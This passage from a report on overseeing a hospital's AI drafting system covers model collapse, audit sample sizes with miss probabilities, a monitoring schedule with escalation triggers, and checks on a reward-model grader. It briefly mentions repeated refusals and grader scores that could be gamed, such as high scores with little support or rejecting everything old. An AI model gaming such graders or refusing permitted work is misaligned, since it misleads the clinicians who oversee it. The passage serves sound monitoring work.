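New training data brings another risk because once clinicians start sending AI drafts unchanged, the archive of "clinician replies" fills up with the target's own writing. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe how repeated training on model-written text makes common patterns more common and erases rare ones, sometimes within a few rounds if there is too little fresh human data. The hospital should therefore record which replies a person wrote.

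### How many outputs to audit

If a share $p$ of outputs is seriously wrong, the chance that a random audit of $n$ outputs contains none of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the error rate is 2%, an audit of 100 items finds no errors about 13% of the time, and an audit of 150 finds none about 5% of the time.

| Serious error rate | Audit of 100 misses all | Audit of 150 misses all | Audit of 300 misses all |
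|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 37% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 47% | 22% |

An audit of 150 that finds no serious errors therefore doesn't rule out an error rate just under 2%. The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every serious error they read. If they notice only 80% and the true error rate is 2%, an audit of 150 will find no errors 9% of the time.

Random audits are poor at finding errors concentrated in one topic. Suppose a revised guideline affects 1% of messages and the target gets all of those wrong. A random audit of 150 messages would miss them all 22% of the time, whereas reviewing the first few replies on that topic would reveal the problem.

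### A monitoring schedule for the hospital

| Sample | When | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 150 random replies | Every month | One serious error: read 20 more replies on the same topic. Three: suspend drafting on the affected topics and look for the cause. |
| 10 replies on each of 10 topics, with rare and high-risk ones first | Every three months | Two serious errors on a topic, or repeated refusals: collect new expert labels for that topic. |
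| 20 replies affected by a revised guideline | Within a week of the revision | Any outdated advice: correct the documents in both prompts and judge the affected labels again. |
| 200 pairs of the target's current drafts, judged by physicians and the grader | Every three months and before any new training | Agreement down by eight points or more: retrain the grader. |
| A fixed set of general tasks, including vague messages and other languages | After every training run | A clear loss: return to the previous version of the target. |

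At ten judgements an hour, the monthly audit takes 15 physician hours. If the true rate of serious errors were 0.5%, only 4% of audits would find three or more. At 2%, 58% would, so the hospital should look more closely before the count reaches three. The eight-point trigger is roughly the margin of error when comparing two separate samples of 200 pairs at 80% agreement.

Software can check for problems between audits. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, the share of outputs rejected, disagreement between graders, and outputs with unusually high scores but little independent support. Physicians should read some of the flagged replies, but the hospital must exclude these replies from its error-rate estimate because they aren't a random sample.

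The revisions can supply test cases. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) compares older and current editions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, and writes scenarios based on the differences. The hospital could do this for each guideline it uses and add some old recommendations that are still valid, so that a grader can't pass by rejecting everything old.
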